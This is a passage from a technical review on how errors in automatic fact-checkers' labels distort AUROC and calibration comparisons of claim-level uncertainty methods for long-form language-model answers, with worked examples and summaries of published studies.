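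The last column shows that AUROC was lower on the full set than on the 100-claim sample. With the same model and the same kind of labels, CCP dropped from 0.74 on the 100 claims to 0.66 on all 3,617, and every other method dropped by 0.04 to 0.06. Human labels for the full set would therefore probably give lower figures than those in the first column.

The sample shows that FActScore mislabels many claims. The 95% interval for its share of wrong labels is about 15% to 31%, far above the 2% error reported for averages. CCP still ranks first with human labels, which is reassuring for the method, but 100 claims are too few to reliably detect a small change in the ranking.

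The first two columns suggest that FActScore and CCP tend to be wrong about the same claims. CCP's AUROC fell only from 0.78 to 0.74 with FActScore's labels. If FActScore's errors were unrelated to CCP's scores, so many wrong labels should have reduced it to about 0.63, because a large share of the claim pairs used to compute it would no longer contain one supported and one unsupported claim.

The published examples fit this explanation. Fadeeva and colleagues list five claims that FActScore mislabelled, and CCP's confidence favoured the wrong label for all five. FActScore rejected the claim that Heisenberg was appointed director of the Max Planck Institute, and CCP gave it a confidence of almost zero, although according to Wikipedia he directed the Max Planck Institute for Physics and Astrophysics. FActScore accepted the claim that Van Gogh was a pastor, which the annotators rejected, and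 CCP gave it 0.86. Five selected examples are weak evidence, but shared errors like these would make CCP look better than it is when it is scored against automatic labels.

### Newer validations

Wan and colleagues asked ten annotators to review FaStfact's output for 400 answers that four models gave to questions from five sources. The table shows how often the annotators agreed with FaStfact's verdicts, first when the label had to match exactly and then when "refuted", "not enough evidence" and "conflicting evidence" counted as the same label.

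| Source of the questions | Exact label | Merged labels |
|---|---|---|
| ExpertQA (specialist questions) | 94.7% | 95.6% |
| HelloBench (open questions and essays) | 95.3% | 96.0% |
| LongFact | 88.8% | 93.4% |
| Factcheck-Bench (general questions) | 77.8% | 91.8% |
| FActScore biographies | 68.7% | 87.5% |
| All | 85.3% | 92.9% |

Agreement was lowest on biographies, the most common test material for claim-level uncertainty. The large gap between the two columns for biographies means that FaStfact often gave the wrong reason for rejecting a claim. A benchmark that used its labels to separate contradicted claims from claims without evidence would contain the same errors.

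The overall figure of 92.9% is much higher than FActScore's 77.2%, but the tests are not equivalent. Wan and colleagues' annotators corrected FaStfact's output instead of labelling the claims from scratch, and people who see a verdict first are more likely to agree with it. People also marked 85% of the LongFact claims as supported, so accepting every claim would have given about 85% agreement there, compared with FaStfact's 93.4%. When two annotators reviewed the same answers, they agreed on 95% of the labels.

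Claims written by people can be much harder to check. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) tested a checker built on an open model with 9 billion parameters, using 293 claims from three public collections. Two of the collections were based on Wikipedia, and the third, AVeriTeC, contained real-world claims. In the first test, the checker searched small stores that contained only the evidence human annotators had selected. Its accuracy on AVeriTeC was still only 65%, with four possible labels. When it had to search the full collections, including some 20 million Wikipedia passages, its accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points. Larger models may do better, but the fall shows how much a validation can depend on how easy the evidence is to find. Repeating the same request could also produce a different verdict.

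### Causes of wrong labels

The most common cause of wrong labels in FActScore is missing evidence. Min and colleagues examined 30 errors made by the version that uses ChatGPT as the judge, and in 70% of them the five retrieved passages neither supported nor contradicted the claim. Some claims are difficult to check from only a few passages. Rejecting the claim that an actor appeared in a particular film, for instance, may require reading the whole page to confirm that the film isn't mentioned. In another 17% of the errors, the right passage was retrieved, but other passages led the judge to the wrong label. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) found that replacing retrieved evidence with the correct evidence raised accuracy by 14 to 22 percentage points.

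A checker can mislabel a claim even when it has the evidence it needs. In Pavlíček and colleagues' first test, the checker labeled 34 claims "not enough information" although the evidence could settle them, and it had all the necessary evidence for 33. For 15 of those 33, the judge itself gave no definite verdict. For the other 18, the judge reached a definite verdict, but the program's consistency rules overturned it.

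One of these was the claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country. The checker found a sentence stating that the holiday does honour them. The judge's written reasoning was correct that this refuted the claim, but its verdict was "supported". Because no passage backed that verdict, the rules changed it to "not enough information". A benchmark that counts "not enough information" as incorrect would get the right label here by luck, since the same change would have given a true claim the wrong label.

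A checker can also miss evidence if it reads only short search snippets. Wan and colleagues give the example "The global smartphone market grew 27% annually from 2010 to 2015". VeriScore found snippets with growth figures for various single years and quarters, and judged the evidence insufficient. FaStfact opened the pages, found a table with sales of 297 million phones in 2010 and 1,424 million in 2015, and labelled the claim "refuted". The label is correct, since sales grew by an average of 37% a year. But FaStfact's reasoning was weak, because it rejected the claim on the grounds that growth varied from year to year, and growth can vary and still average 27%.

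A false biography can look entirely accurate when it combines facts about people who share a name. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) describes a biography in which a Llama model wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The first date belongs to a swimmer and the second to a man in American football. Wikipedia supports each claim for one Dick Hanley or another, so the biography has a FActScore of 100%, although no single person matches it.

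To measure the problem, Chiang and Lee collected 500 names that several people on Wikipedia share. They gave the models passages about these people and asked for biographies. They also defined a stricter score, D-FActScore, which groups the claims that a reader would take to be about one person and checks the whole group against a single person's page. Human annotators applied both scores to 100 biographies from each of three models:

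| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8% | 78.4% |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% |

For Llama, about 16% of the claims were true of someone with the right name but not of the person the biography seemed to describe. Llama scored higher than Tulu on FActScore but lower on D-FActScore because it copied more sentences from the passages and was worse at distinguishing people with the same name. An automatic version of D-FActScore missed some of these errors and gave Llama 86.4%. Chiang and Lee deliberately chose ambiguous names, so the rates would be far lower for ordinary ones. Checkers that use only one person's page avoid most of the problem.

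Evidence can be out of date or wrong. One page that FaStfact retrieved for the smartphone claim includes figures for 2024 but also states that sales "are also expected to grow in 2021". A checker given only that passage could mistake the old forecast for a current one. Wikipedia also contains errors. Min and colleagues found a page whose text lists various debut awards for Sajid Nadiadwala, the director of the film *Kick*, while a table on the same page lists only one. The news article that the page cites does not support the larger number.

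A model that checks claims from memory tends to accept too many of them. When Min and colleagues asked ChatGPT to check claims from biographies it had written, it accepted 90% without any passages and 65% with them. People found support for 58%. But poor evidence can make a model less accurate than no evidence. In one experiment in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, a leading commercial model was less accurate with retrieved evidence than with the claim alone.

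Finally, some claims have no clearly correct label. When Min and colleagues' annotators disagreed, about 70% of the cases were open to interpretation and 21% were mistakes. Chadwick Boseman produced one music video, so people can reasonably differ on whether he "was a producer". Another claim was that a building was the first in Edmonton with a certificate from LEED, a rating system for green buildings. According to Wikipedia, it was the first in the city to achieve LEED Gold. A better search or a better judge wouldn't settle whether Wikipedia supports the claim, because the answer depends on how strictly one reads it.

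## When wrong labels change the ranking of methods

If labelling errors are unrelated to the confidence scores, they shrink the differences between uncertainty methods but leave their expected order the same. But if a checker tends to reject the same true claims that one method scores low, a few percent of wrong labels can put a worse method ahead. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) analyses both cases for short answers, and the mathematics is the same for claims.

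### Errors unrelated to the confidence score

Suppose a checker's web search fails at random for some claims, and the checker labels those claims "incorrect" by default. Its errors are then score-independent, meaning that a true claim with a high confidence score is as likely to be mislabeled as a true claim with a low one.

Let *a* be the share of "correct" labels that are right, *b* the share of "incorrect" labels that are right, and *A* the method's true AUROC. The measured AUROC compares claims labelled "correct" with claims labelled "incorrect", and each pair belongs to one of four kinds:

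| Claim labelled "correct" is really | Claim labelled "incorrect" is really | Share of pairs | Chance that the first has the higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct | incorrect | a × b | A |
| correct | correct | a × (1 − b) | 0.5 |
| incorrect | incorrect | (1 − a) × b | 0.5 |
| incorrect | correct | (1 − a) × (1 − b) | 1 − A |

In the second and third rows, both claims have the same true status. Since the label errors are unrelated to the scores, each claim is equally likely to rank higher. In the last row both labels are wrong, so the method gets credit only when it ranks the pair the wrong way round. Multiplying each share by its chance and adding the four results gives

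measured AUROC = 0.5 + (a + b − 1) × (true AUROC − 0.5).

Because *a* and *b* describe the labels, they are the same for every method. Every AUROC therefore moves towards 0.5 by the same proportion, and the expected order of the methods stays the same as long as *a* + *b* is greater than 1. If the sum equals 1, the labels contain no information and every method gets an AUROC of 0.5. If it is below 1, the order reverses, but this requires labels that are worse than random.

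Research on training classifiers with faulty labels uses the same model. *Noise-tolerant fair classification* (2019) treats each labelled class as a mixture of the two true classes, with a condition equivalent to a + b > 1. According to *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019), Menon and colleagues first showed in 2015 that optimising AUROC on such labels gives the same classifier as optimising it on clean ones.

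An audit by Amatya and colleagues gives realistic error rates for VeriScore. Two members of the team labelled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Among the claims on which they agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of those it had accepted and 65% of those it had rejected. If its errors did not depend on a method's uncertainty scores, a true AUROC of 0.80 would be measured as 0.69, and a lead of 0.05 over another method would shrink to 0.03. A perfect method would get only 0.81. The audit figures leave out claims on which the two annotators disagreed, which are probably harder to label, so the real effect could be larger.

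The expected order is also an average over many possible test sets. In a single test set, a smaller lead is easier to lose by chance. Detecting a lead that has shrunk to 62% of its true size takes about 2.6 times as many claims, other things being equal.

### Unbalanced test sets

Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, give a simpler formula. They assume that every label flips with the same probability *p*, whether the claim is correct or not:

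measured AUROC = (1 − 2p) × true AUROC + p.

Amit and colleagues instead calculate the expected change in AUROC from *e* random label errors among *N* claims as (e ÷ N) × |2A − 1|. Both results are the general formula with a = b = 1 − p, where p = e ÷ N. This holds when half the claims are correct. Amit and colleagues state this condition in their theorem, while Ielanskyi and colleagues mention it only in an appendix.

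In most long-form test sets, far more than half the claims are correct. If a set has 850 correct and 150 incorrect claims, and a checker mislabels 10% of each group at random, it labels 85 true claims "incorrect" and 15 false claims "correct". Then 98% of its 780 "correct" labels are right, but only 61% of its 220 "incorrect" labels are. A true AUROC of 0.80 falls to 0.68, whereas it would fall to 0.74 if the set had equal numbers of correct and incorrect claims.

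The table shows the effect of the same 10% error rate on different test sets:

| Share of claims that are correct | a | b | True AUROC of 0.80 becomes | Perfect method gets | Lead of 0.05 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.040 |
| 70% | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.037 |
| 85% | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.030 |
| 95% | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.016 |

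The lower rows are realistic, since the share of incorrect claims in Fadeeva and colleagues' test sets ranged from 6% to 29%. They also show a problem with comparing AUROCs across language models. A method can rank claims equally well for two models but appear much worse for the more accurate one, because true claims wrongly labeled incorrect make up more of that model's "incorrect" labels.

Santilli and colleagues call *a* and *b* the true positive rate and the true negative rate, but these names normally refer to the share of correct claims that a checker accepts and the share of incorrect claims that it rejects. Both shares are 90% in every row of the table, and putting them into the general formula would wrongly give 0.74 each time.

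### Calibration is less robust than ranking

Label errors that are independent of the methods' scores can reverse how two methods rank on calibration, even though they preserve the expected order on AUROC. Suppose a method gives a large group of claims a confidence of 0.95, and 95% of them are correct. If 10% of the labels flip, the share labelled "correct" is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86, so the method looks overconfident by nine percentage points. Similarly, if 5% of the claims given a confidence of 0.05 are correct, 14% would be labelled "correct", and the method would look underconfident on those claims.

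Now suppose a second method gives the first group a confidence of 0.86. It is underconfident, but the wrong labels make it look perfectly calibrated:

| Metric (lower is better) | Confidence 0.95 | Confidence 0.86 |
|---|---|---|
| ECE, true labels | 0 | 0.09 |
| ECE, 10% of labels flipped | 0.09 | 0 |
| Brier score, true labels | 0.048 | 0.056 |
| Brier score, 10% of labels flipped | 0.129 | 0.120 |

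The same mistake can end up in a finished system when researchers use labelled examples to convert raw scores into probabilities. A system calibrated on these labels would show users a confidence of 0.86 for claims that are correct 95% of the time.

### The worst case

The effect of a given number of wrong labels also depends on which claims are mislabeled. Amit and colleagues prove that, in a balanced test set, *e* wrong labels among *N* can shift AUROC by up to 2e ÷ N, whatever its initial value. With 100 wrong labels among 1,000 claims, the maximum shift is 0.20. If those 100 errors are random, the expected shift for a method with a true AUROC of 0.80 is 0.06.

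For example, the worst case can arise in a test set with 500 correct and 500 incorrect claims. A method ranks 400 of the correct claims above every incorrect one and the other 100 below every incorrect one, so its true AUROC is 0.80. The checker rejects 100 of the correct claims.

| Correct claims that the checker rejects | Measured AUROC |
|---|---|
| 100 at random | 0.75 |
| The 100 that the method ranks lowest | 1.00 |
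| The 100 that the method ranks highest | 0.63 |

All three rows have the same share of wrong labels, 10%, and the same *a* and *b*. In each row, all of the "correct" labels and 83% of the "incorrect" labels are right. An audit that reported only these rates could not distinguish the three cases.

In an unbalanced set, a single labelling error in the smaller class can change AUROC more. If 150 of 1,000 claims are incorrect and the true AUROC is 0.80, relabelling the highest-scoring incorrect claim as "correct" raises AUROC by almost 0.006. In a balanced set of the same size, no single error can shift AUROC by more than about 0.002.

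### Errors related to the confidence score

Real checkers are unlikely to reject exactly the claims that a method ranks lowest, but a weaker match can still reverse the ranking of methods. For example, a test set might contain 700 true claims about well-known facts, 100 true claims about rare facts that the checker's source does not mention, and 200 false claims. The checker labels the 100 claims about rare facts "incorrect" and makes no other mistakes.

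Method A mostly measures how familiar a fact is. It ranks a common truth above either a rare truth or a falsehood with probability 0.75, but cannot distinguish rare truths from falsehoods. Method B ranks any truth, common or rare, above a falsehood with probability 0.75, but does not distinguish common truths from rare ones.

With true labels, 800 claims are correct and 200 are incorrect. B's AUROC is 0.75. A's is (700 × 0.75 + 100 × 0.5) ÷ 800 = 0.72, because A does no better than chance at separating the 100 rare truths from the incorrect claims.

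Under the checker's labels, 700 claims count as "correct" and 300 as "incorrect". A gets 0.75, because it ranks a common truth above a false claim or a rare truth with that probability. B gets (200 × 0.75 + 100 × 0.5) ÷ 300 = 0.67, because it scores the 100 rare truths, which the checker labels "incorrect", as high as the common ones.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| True AUROC | 0.72 | 0.75 |
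| AUROC with the checker's labels | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| AUROC if researchers drop the rare truths | 0.75 | 0.75 |

A larger true lead would not keep B ahead of A under the checker's labels. If B ranked truths above falsehoods with probability 0.80, the checker's labels would give it only 0.70. If the test set had only 40 rare truths, this stronger version of B would tie with A at 0.75. Its true lead would be 0.06, and only about 4% of the labels would be wrong.

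The label errors are independent of B's scores but depend on A's. B gives rare and common truths similar scores, so its result follows the general formula with a = 1 and b = 0.67. The same formula gives 0.65 for A, which is 0.10 too low. A single error rate for a checker therefore isn't enough to predict how much its mistakes help or harm each method.

Santilli and colleagues state that a method's AUROC comes out too high when, among claims with the same true status, the checker is more likely to accept those in which the method is confident. The AUROC comes out too low when the checker is less likely to accept them.

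Ielanskyi and colleagues also give a formula for systematic label errors, but it does not predict the reversal in this example. The formula separates pairs with two correct labels, two wrong labels, or one of each, and assumes that a method ranks pairs with one wrong label no better than chance. For method A, however, each of those pairs consists of a common truth and a rare truth, which the method ranks in the order of their labels 75% of the time. With the class sizes as labelled, the formula would give both methods 0.67. The formula was accurate in simulations with randomly generated data, probably because the assumption held there.

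### Experiments with short answers

Santilli and colleagues tested whether the choice of labelling procedure changes the ranking of uncertainty methods. They applied eight methods to brief, one-sentence answers from four models, each with about 7 billion parameters, on four question-answering datasets. Seven labelling procedures compared these answers with reference answers by counting shared words, comparing numerical representations of meaning, or using a language model as a judge.

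The ranking of the methods changed with the labelling procedure, partly because of answer length. Suppose the reference answer is "Paris" and a model writes "The capital of France is Paris". The answer contains the whole reference, but only one of its six words is in the reference, so its F1 score under ROUGE-L, a common measure of word overlap, is 0.29. With the usual threshold of 0.5, the label is "incorrect", while the one-word answer "Paris" would be "correct". Methods that multiply token probabilities also tend to give longer answers lower confidence scores, so the evaluation rewards them for assigning low confidence to a correct answer.

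Counting the tokens or characters in each answer worked about as well as established uncertainty methods when the labels came from several of the overlap and similarity measures, but it came last when a language model judged the answers. To find out which labels were more accurate, Santilli and colleagues had four people judge each of 450 answers. The people agreed most with two model-based judges, followed by a version of ROUGE-L that does not penalise extra words. The ranking of uncertainty methods was also more stable across these three labelling methods.

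Ielanskyi and colleagues tested how far someone could exploit the choice. They first ranked 14 methods, including two that only measure length, using the average results from several language-model judges. For each method, they then selected the labelling procedure that made it look best. Thirteen of the 14 appeared among the top three more often:

| Method | In the top three, reference labels | In the top three, most favourable labels |
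|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 13% | 44% |
| Lowest token probability | 13% | 50% |
| Length of the answer | 31% | 56% |
| Semantic entropy | 13% | 33% |

Semantic entropy groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely the model's probability is spread over the groups. The experiment does not suggest that anyone has deliberately chosen labels in this way, but a researcher who tries several reasonable procedures and keeps the one with the clearest results could get a similar improvement unintentionally.

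Some of the disagreement came from the software. Widely used implementations return zero if either text has fewer than two words for ROUGE-2 or four words for BLEU, and most of the reference answers had only one or two. Even a completely correct answer could therefore score zero. Language-model judgments also vary randomly. With a single judge, the standard deviation of a method's measured AUROC could reach 0.04, as large as many of the differences papers report between methods.

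*A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) compared human and automatic labels on 300 questions, using four models and seven uncertainty methods. It grouped the automatic judges by their F1 against the human labels. The table shows how the measured AUROC changed when automatic labels replaced human ones, averaged over the 12 combinations of model and question set.

| Automatic judges | Change for the method that ranked first with human labels | Change for the method that ranked last |
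|---|---|---|
| F1 above 0.7 | −0.04 | 0.00 |
| F1 below 0.3 | −0.12 | +0.12 |

Score-independent errors can explain a fall in the best method's AUROC, which has the furthest to fall towards 0.5, but they never raise the expected AUROC of a method that is already better than chance. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on one question set, the entropy of the sampled answers was the worst method with human labels, with an AUROC of 0.67. With the poor judges' labels, its AUROC averaged 0.96 and it usually ranked first or second. These judges' errors must therefore have been strongly related to the entropy scores.

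Singling out the method that came first with human labels probably exaggerates the pattern. Each combination had only 100 answers, so that method was probably also a little lucky, and other labels would remove some of that luck. Even so, judges with similar F1 scores produced quite different rankings of the methods, even when those scores were between 0.8 and 0.9. F1 depends on how many labels are wrong, but not on whether the errors fall on claims with high or low confidence.

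Few researchers check for either problem. Ilia and Aziz reviewed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text and found that 61 used automatic labels. Only 14 of those compared the labels with human judgments.

### Little direct evidence for long-form claims

No published study appears to have relabeled a large set of long-form claims with several fact-checkers and ranked the same uncertainty methods under each checker's labels. Ilia and Aziz leave long answers to future work, and neither Santilli and colleagues nor Ielanskyi and colleagues tested claims from long answers. Fan and colleagues used the same checker for both of their datasets, so their results cannot show how the methods would rank under a different one.

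The closest experiment is Fadeeva and colleagues' comparison on 100 biography claims, in which CCP ranked first with both human and FActScore labels. Under the general formula, even a perfect method would have a measured AUROC of only about 0.73 with FActScore's error rates on those claims, but CCP had 0.74. This is another sign that label errors depend on the method's scores, though the sample is very small.

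Studies have compared fact-checkers by how they rank text-generating systems. *Verify with Caution* (2025) reports how well seven checker configurations reproduced human rankings of such systems on six datasets. The average Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.62 and 0.84. If there are no ties, this means the checkers put 81% to 92% of system pairs in the same order as the human rankings. On one dataset, the correlation was 0.87 for the best checker and 0.33 for the worst.

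Amatya and colleagues likewise found that switching from web evidence to Wikipedia changed the ranking of the language models they tested. Neither result directly measures the effect on uncertainty methods, which depends on the individual labels, but both show that the choice of checker can change rankings as well as overall scores.

The missing experiment would not be especially difficult, because researchers could keep the answers, claims and confidence scores from an existing study and replace only the labels. Any change in the ranking of methods would then come from the checker.

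### Likely shared causes

A checker usually does not see the confidence scores, and most uncertainty methods do not use the checker's labels. Santilli and colleagues therefore reason that if the scores are related to the checker's errors, some property of the question or answer must affect both. For claims, that property is most likely rarity. Wikipedia often lacks minor facts and facts about obscure people, and a language model is also likely to be less certain of them.

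The direction of the known errors supports this. In the audit by Amatya and colleagues, VeriScore's errors were mostly claims that it rejected but both people accepted. Its values for *a* and *b* were 0.97 and 0.65, close to the 1 and 0.67 in the example with methods A and B. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) also criticises FActScore for rejecting supported facts. The audit doesn't show whether the wrongly rejected claims were rare facts.

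Wrong labels on rarely mentioned details could favour some families of methods over others. A true but minor detail may appear in only one or two of the sampled answers, so claim-response entailment gives it a low score. Question-based consistency asks about the detail directly, and the model may then answer correctly every time, which gives the detail a high score. If the detail is labelled "incorrect" because Wikipedia omits it, the label counts in favour of the first method and against the second. Bouchard and colleagues found that claim-response entailment performed as well as or better than question-based methods, but they used labels that treat facts missing from an article as incorrect. Part of its advantage could come from the labels, although their experiment can't show how much.

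Claim length is another plausible cause. A long claim contains more details, and a checker may reject it because the evidence omits just one of them. Multiplying token probabilities also gives long claims lower scores, which is partly justified because more details can be wrong. The measured AUROC is too high only to the extent that the checker wrongly rejects long true claims more often than short true ones. Researchers could test for this bias by including claim length as a baseline, as Santilli and colleagues did with answer length. If length alone ranks claims much better under a checker's labels than under human labels, the checker is probably biased by length.

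The evidence for position in the answer is weaker. Amit and colleagues measured calibration throughout long answers to tasks with exactly computable solutions. The ECE of average token probability rose from about 0.2 near the beginning to over 0.5 near the end, so the relationship between this score and accuracy changes with position. A fact-checker might also make more mistakes on later claims, perhaps because these claims contain more minor details or depend on names from earlier sentences, but this is a conjecture. The calibration result may also not carry over from matrix calculations to biographies.

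Using one model as both the judge and the source of the confidence scores can cause the opposite error, labeling false claims "correct". Suppose a test set has 800 true claims, 160 ordinary falsehoods and 40 popular misconceptions that the model believes. Method C uses the model's own confidence. It ranks truths above ordinary falsehoods with probability 0.80 but scores the misconceptions as highly as truths. Method D uses a different model, which scores both kinds of falsehood alike and ranks truths above them with probability 0.78.

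The true AUROC is (160 × 0.80 + 40 × 0.5) ÷ 200 = 0.74 for C and 0.78 for D. If the first model is also the judge and accepts the misconceptions, C's measured AUROC is 0.80. D's is (800 × 0.78 + 40 × 0.5) ÷ 840 = 0.77, because D correctly gave low scores to 40 claims labeled "correct". Again, only 4% of the labels are wrong.

Santilli and colleagues warn about this overlap but expect the low error rate of language-model judges to limit its effect. That is reasonable when the judge compares a short answer with a reference answer. But claim checkers have to find and interpret their own evidence, and they make more mistakes.

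A method's ranking probably depends most on the choice of labels when the method is trained on the same kind of labels later used to grade it. A probe is a small classifier that predicts from a language model's internal activations whether a statement is correct. Santilli and colleagues trained probes on labels from a language-model judge and on labels from ROUGE-L, and the probes' performance relative to other methods varied greatly with the labels used for testing. A probe trained on a checker's verdicts can learn the checker's systematic mistakes. Keeping the training and test claims separate does not prevent this, because the checker makes the same kinds of mistakes on both.

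In the test set with 100 rare truths, a probe that reproduced the checker's labels exactly would have a measured AUROC of 1.00 but a true AUROC of 0.94. A probe that gave every true claim one score and every false claim a single lower score would have a true AUROC of 1.00 but a measured AUROC of 0.83 against the checker's labels.

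## What published comparisons of methods agree on

Five studies compare confidence scores for claims in long answers, and each ranks a different method first. Most of the disagreement comes from which methods each study tested and how it chose and labelled the claims. The studies mostly agree on large differences between methods. On biographies, for example, both studies that test the two methods find that measuring agreement between sampled answers works better than asking the model how confident it is. The studies disagree mainly about differences of a few hundredths of AUROC.

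| Study | Prompts | Unit | Fact-checker | Unverifiable claims | Metric | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | 100 people, 100 PopQA subjects | Claims merged from five answers | GPT-4 Turbo with the Wikipedia article | Dropped | AUROC, AUPRC | Closeness centrality |
| Vashurin and colleagues | 100 people, in four languages | Claims from one answer | GPT-4, with no retrieval described | Dropped (at most 8%) | AUROC, AUPRC | CCP |
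| Bakman and colleagues | 50 people, 50 LongFact prompts | Claims from one answer | SAFE | Probably incorrect | PRR | Asking new questions about each claim |
| Bouchard and colleagues | 500 people, 400 science and geography subjects | Claims or sentences from one answer | Gemini 2.5 Flash with the Wikipedia article | Opinions dropped, missing facts incorrect | AUROC, AUPRC | Claim-response entailment, level with graph methods |
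| Fan and colleagues | 50 people, 50 LongFact subjects | Claims from five answers | GPT-4o with Wikipedia passages | Unclear | AUROC | IUQ |

In four of the five studies, the winning method came from the team that ran the comparison or from one that shared members with it. Jiang and colleagues proposed closeness centrality, which scores a claim by its average distance from everything else in the network of claims and answers. Fadeeva, who led the work on CCP, is also an author of the study in which CCP won. Bakman and colleagues proposed the strategy that did best in their own tests, and Fan and colleagues designed IUQ.

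CCP also came first among a limited set of methods. Vashurin and colleagues compared it with other token-probability methods and with P(True), which prompts the model to judge whether a claim is true. They left out methods that compare sampled answers because another answer may never mention the claim. Claim-response entailment treats that omission as a reason for doubt, and it works much better than CCP. Fan and colleagues tested CCP and a yes-or-no form of claim-response entailment on the same claims from five open models. On biographies the averages were 0.65 for CCP and 0.85 for entailment, and on LongFact they were 0.53 and 0.73. The smallest gap for any model was 0.12. CCP's remaining advantage is that it needs only one answer.

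### Ten settings in one study

Bouchard and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of methods based on sampled text. They used five models and two sets of prompts, and sampled ten extra answers to each prompt. The table gives AUROCs for biographies first, then for FactScore-STEM-Geo, their science and geography set.

| Model | Claim-response entailment | Best graph method | Stated confidence | Best question-based method |
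|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.79 / 0.67 | 0.80 / 0.67 | 0.65 / 0.61 | 0.65 / 0.59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 / 0.67 | 0.76 / 0.67 | 0.59 / 0.58 | 0.64 / 0.56 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.77 / 0.72 | 0.78 / 0.72 | 0.66 / 0.65 | 0.62 / 0.58 |
| GPT-4o | 0.72 / 0.70 | 0.73 / 0.70 | 0.61 / 0.63 | 0.62 / 0.56 |
| Llama 4 | 0.79 / 0.67 | 0.79 / 0.66 | 0.69 / 0.63 | 0.63 / 0.58 |

The best AUROC in each of the ten settings is between 0.67 and 0.80, and claim-response entailment is always within 0.01 of the best. It leads narrowly in two settings (three according to the paper's text), and a graph method leads narrowly in the others. The graph methods' leads are slightly overstated because the graph result is the best of five scores, chosen separately for each setting.

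Entailment also takes much less compute than the graph methods. With ten sampled answers, it takes about 11 additional model calls and 250 comparisons per prompt, while the graph methods take about 31 and 750. Going from five sampled answers to ten usually adds less than 0.01 to entailment's AUROC, so five are enough for most purposes.

Entailment's average AUROC falls from 0.77 on biographies to 0.69 on FactScore-STEM-Geo, although the share of correct claims is similar in both. One likely reason is that the biographies mix famous and obscure people, so a score can rank many pairs of claims correctly just by detecting how well the model knows each person. The subjects in FactScore-STEM-Geo all have long Wikipedia articles, so the model's knowledge of them probably varies less.

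The results for whole answers support this explanation. Bouchard and colleagues averaged the claim scores in each answer and correlated the averages with the share of correct claims. For entailment, the correlation was 0.56 to 0.73 on biographies but only 0.09 to 0.50 on FactScore-STEM-Geo. The two GPT models had the smallest falls in both correlation and AUROC.

The ranking of methods for whole answers also changes with the dataset. On biographies, the graph scores closeness and harmonic centrality had the highest correlations, with entailment close behind. On FactScore-STEM-Geo, a question-based score that checks whether the model's replies contradict each other did better than these scores, with correlations of 0.37 to 0.61, even though question-based scores were poor at ranking single claims. For Llama 4, its correlation was 0.48 and entailment's was 0.09. With 400 answers, chance alone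 is very unlikely to produce a gap that large.

Omissions may be part of the explanation. Entailment gives a low average score to an accurate answer full of unusual details, because the other answers leave those details out. Contradiction-based scores don't penalise omissions. Consistent with this, a version of claim-response scoring that measures only contradiction also beat entailment on whole answers from all five models on this set.

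### Claims compared with sentences

Scoring claims gave a higher AUROC than scoring sentences in all ten settings, by 0.05 to 0.12 with the best method for each unit. The two tests use different labels, and one wrong detail makes a whole sentence incorrect, so the difference doesn't show that smaller units make the same errors easier to find.

Sentence labels are also less reliable than claim labels. When GPT-4o regraded samples of the text, it agreed with Gemini 2.5 Flash on 89% to 92% of claims but only 82% to 85% of sentences. If GPT-4o's labels were correct and Gemini's errors were unrelated to the confidence scores, correcting for those errors would shrink entailment's average advantage on claims in biographies from 0.08 to about 0.05. This is only a rough estimate because GPT-4o also makes mistakes, but label noise could plausibly explain a substantial part of the gap.

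### One model in several roles

Gemini 2.5 Flash split the answers into claims, merged the claims for the graph methods, wrote the questions and graded the results. It was also one of the five models under test. To check whether it graded its own text more favourably, Bouchard and colleagues had GPT-4o regrade 400 claims from each of four models. The two judges agreed on 91.8% of the claims from Gemini 2.5 Flash and 92.0% of those from GPT-4o, so there is no clear sign of this bias.

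However, the check is limited because all four models and both judges come from Google or OpenAI, and the sample contained no claims from Llama 4. It also compared verdicts but not the resulting rankings of methods. If GPT-4o received the same instructions as Gemini, it also rejected facts missing from the Wikipedia article. Both judges may therefore have rejected the same true claims, and comparing their verdicts would not detect those errors.

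When Gemini graded Llama 4's text instead of its own, entailment and the graph methods were still well ahead of stated confidence and question-based scores. Self-grading is therefore unlikely to have produced the main ranking, but it could still affect differences of 0.01.

### Why closeness centrality has a clear lead in only one study

Jiang and colleagues compared closeness centrality with simple agreement, the share of sampled answers that support a claim. With five answers, closeness centrality scored 0.03 to 0.06 higher for every model on both of their main datasets. Bouchard and colleagues found that it scored higher than entailment by about 0.01 or less on biographies and lower by about 0.01 on FactScore-STEM-Geo. Fan and colleagues found that it scored 0.008 higher on biographies and 0.009 lower on LongFact.

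Ties explain some of this. Agreement among five answers can take only a few values, so many claims get the same score, and each tied pair earns half a point in AUROC. Closeness can separate them. For example, suppose three answers contain five different claims:

- The first answer supports claims P, Q, R and X.
- The second supports P and Q.
- The third supports R and Y.

Only one answer supports X and only one supports Y, so both have an agreement of 1/3. In a graph that links each claim to every answer supporting it, the distances from X to the other seven points add up to 17, while those from Y add up to 23. Closeness is the number of other points divided by this total, which gives 0.41 for X and 0.30 for Y. X scores higher because it comes from an answer that shares more claims with the others.

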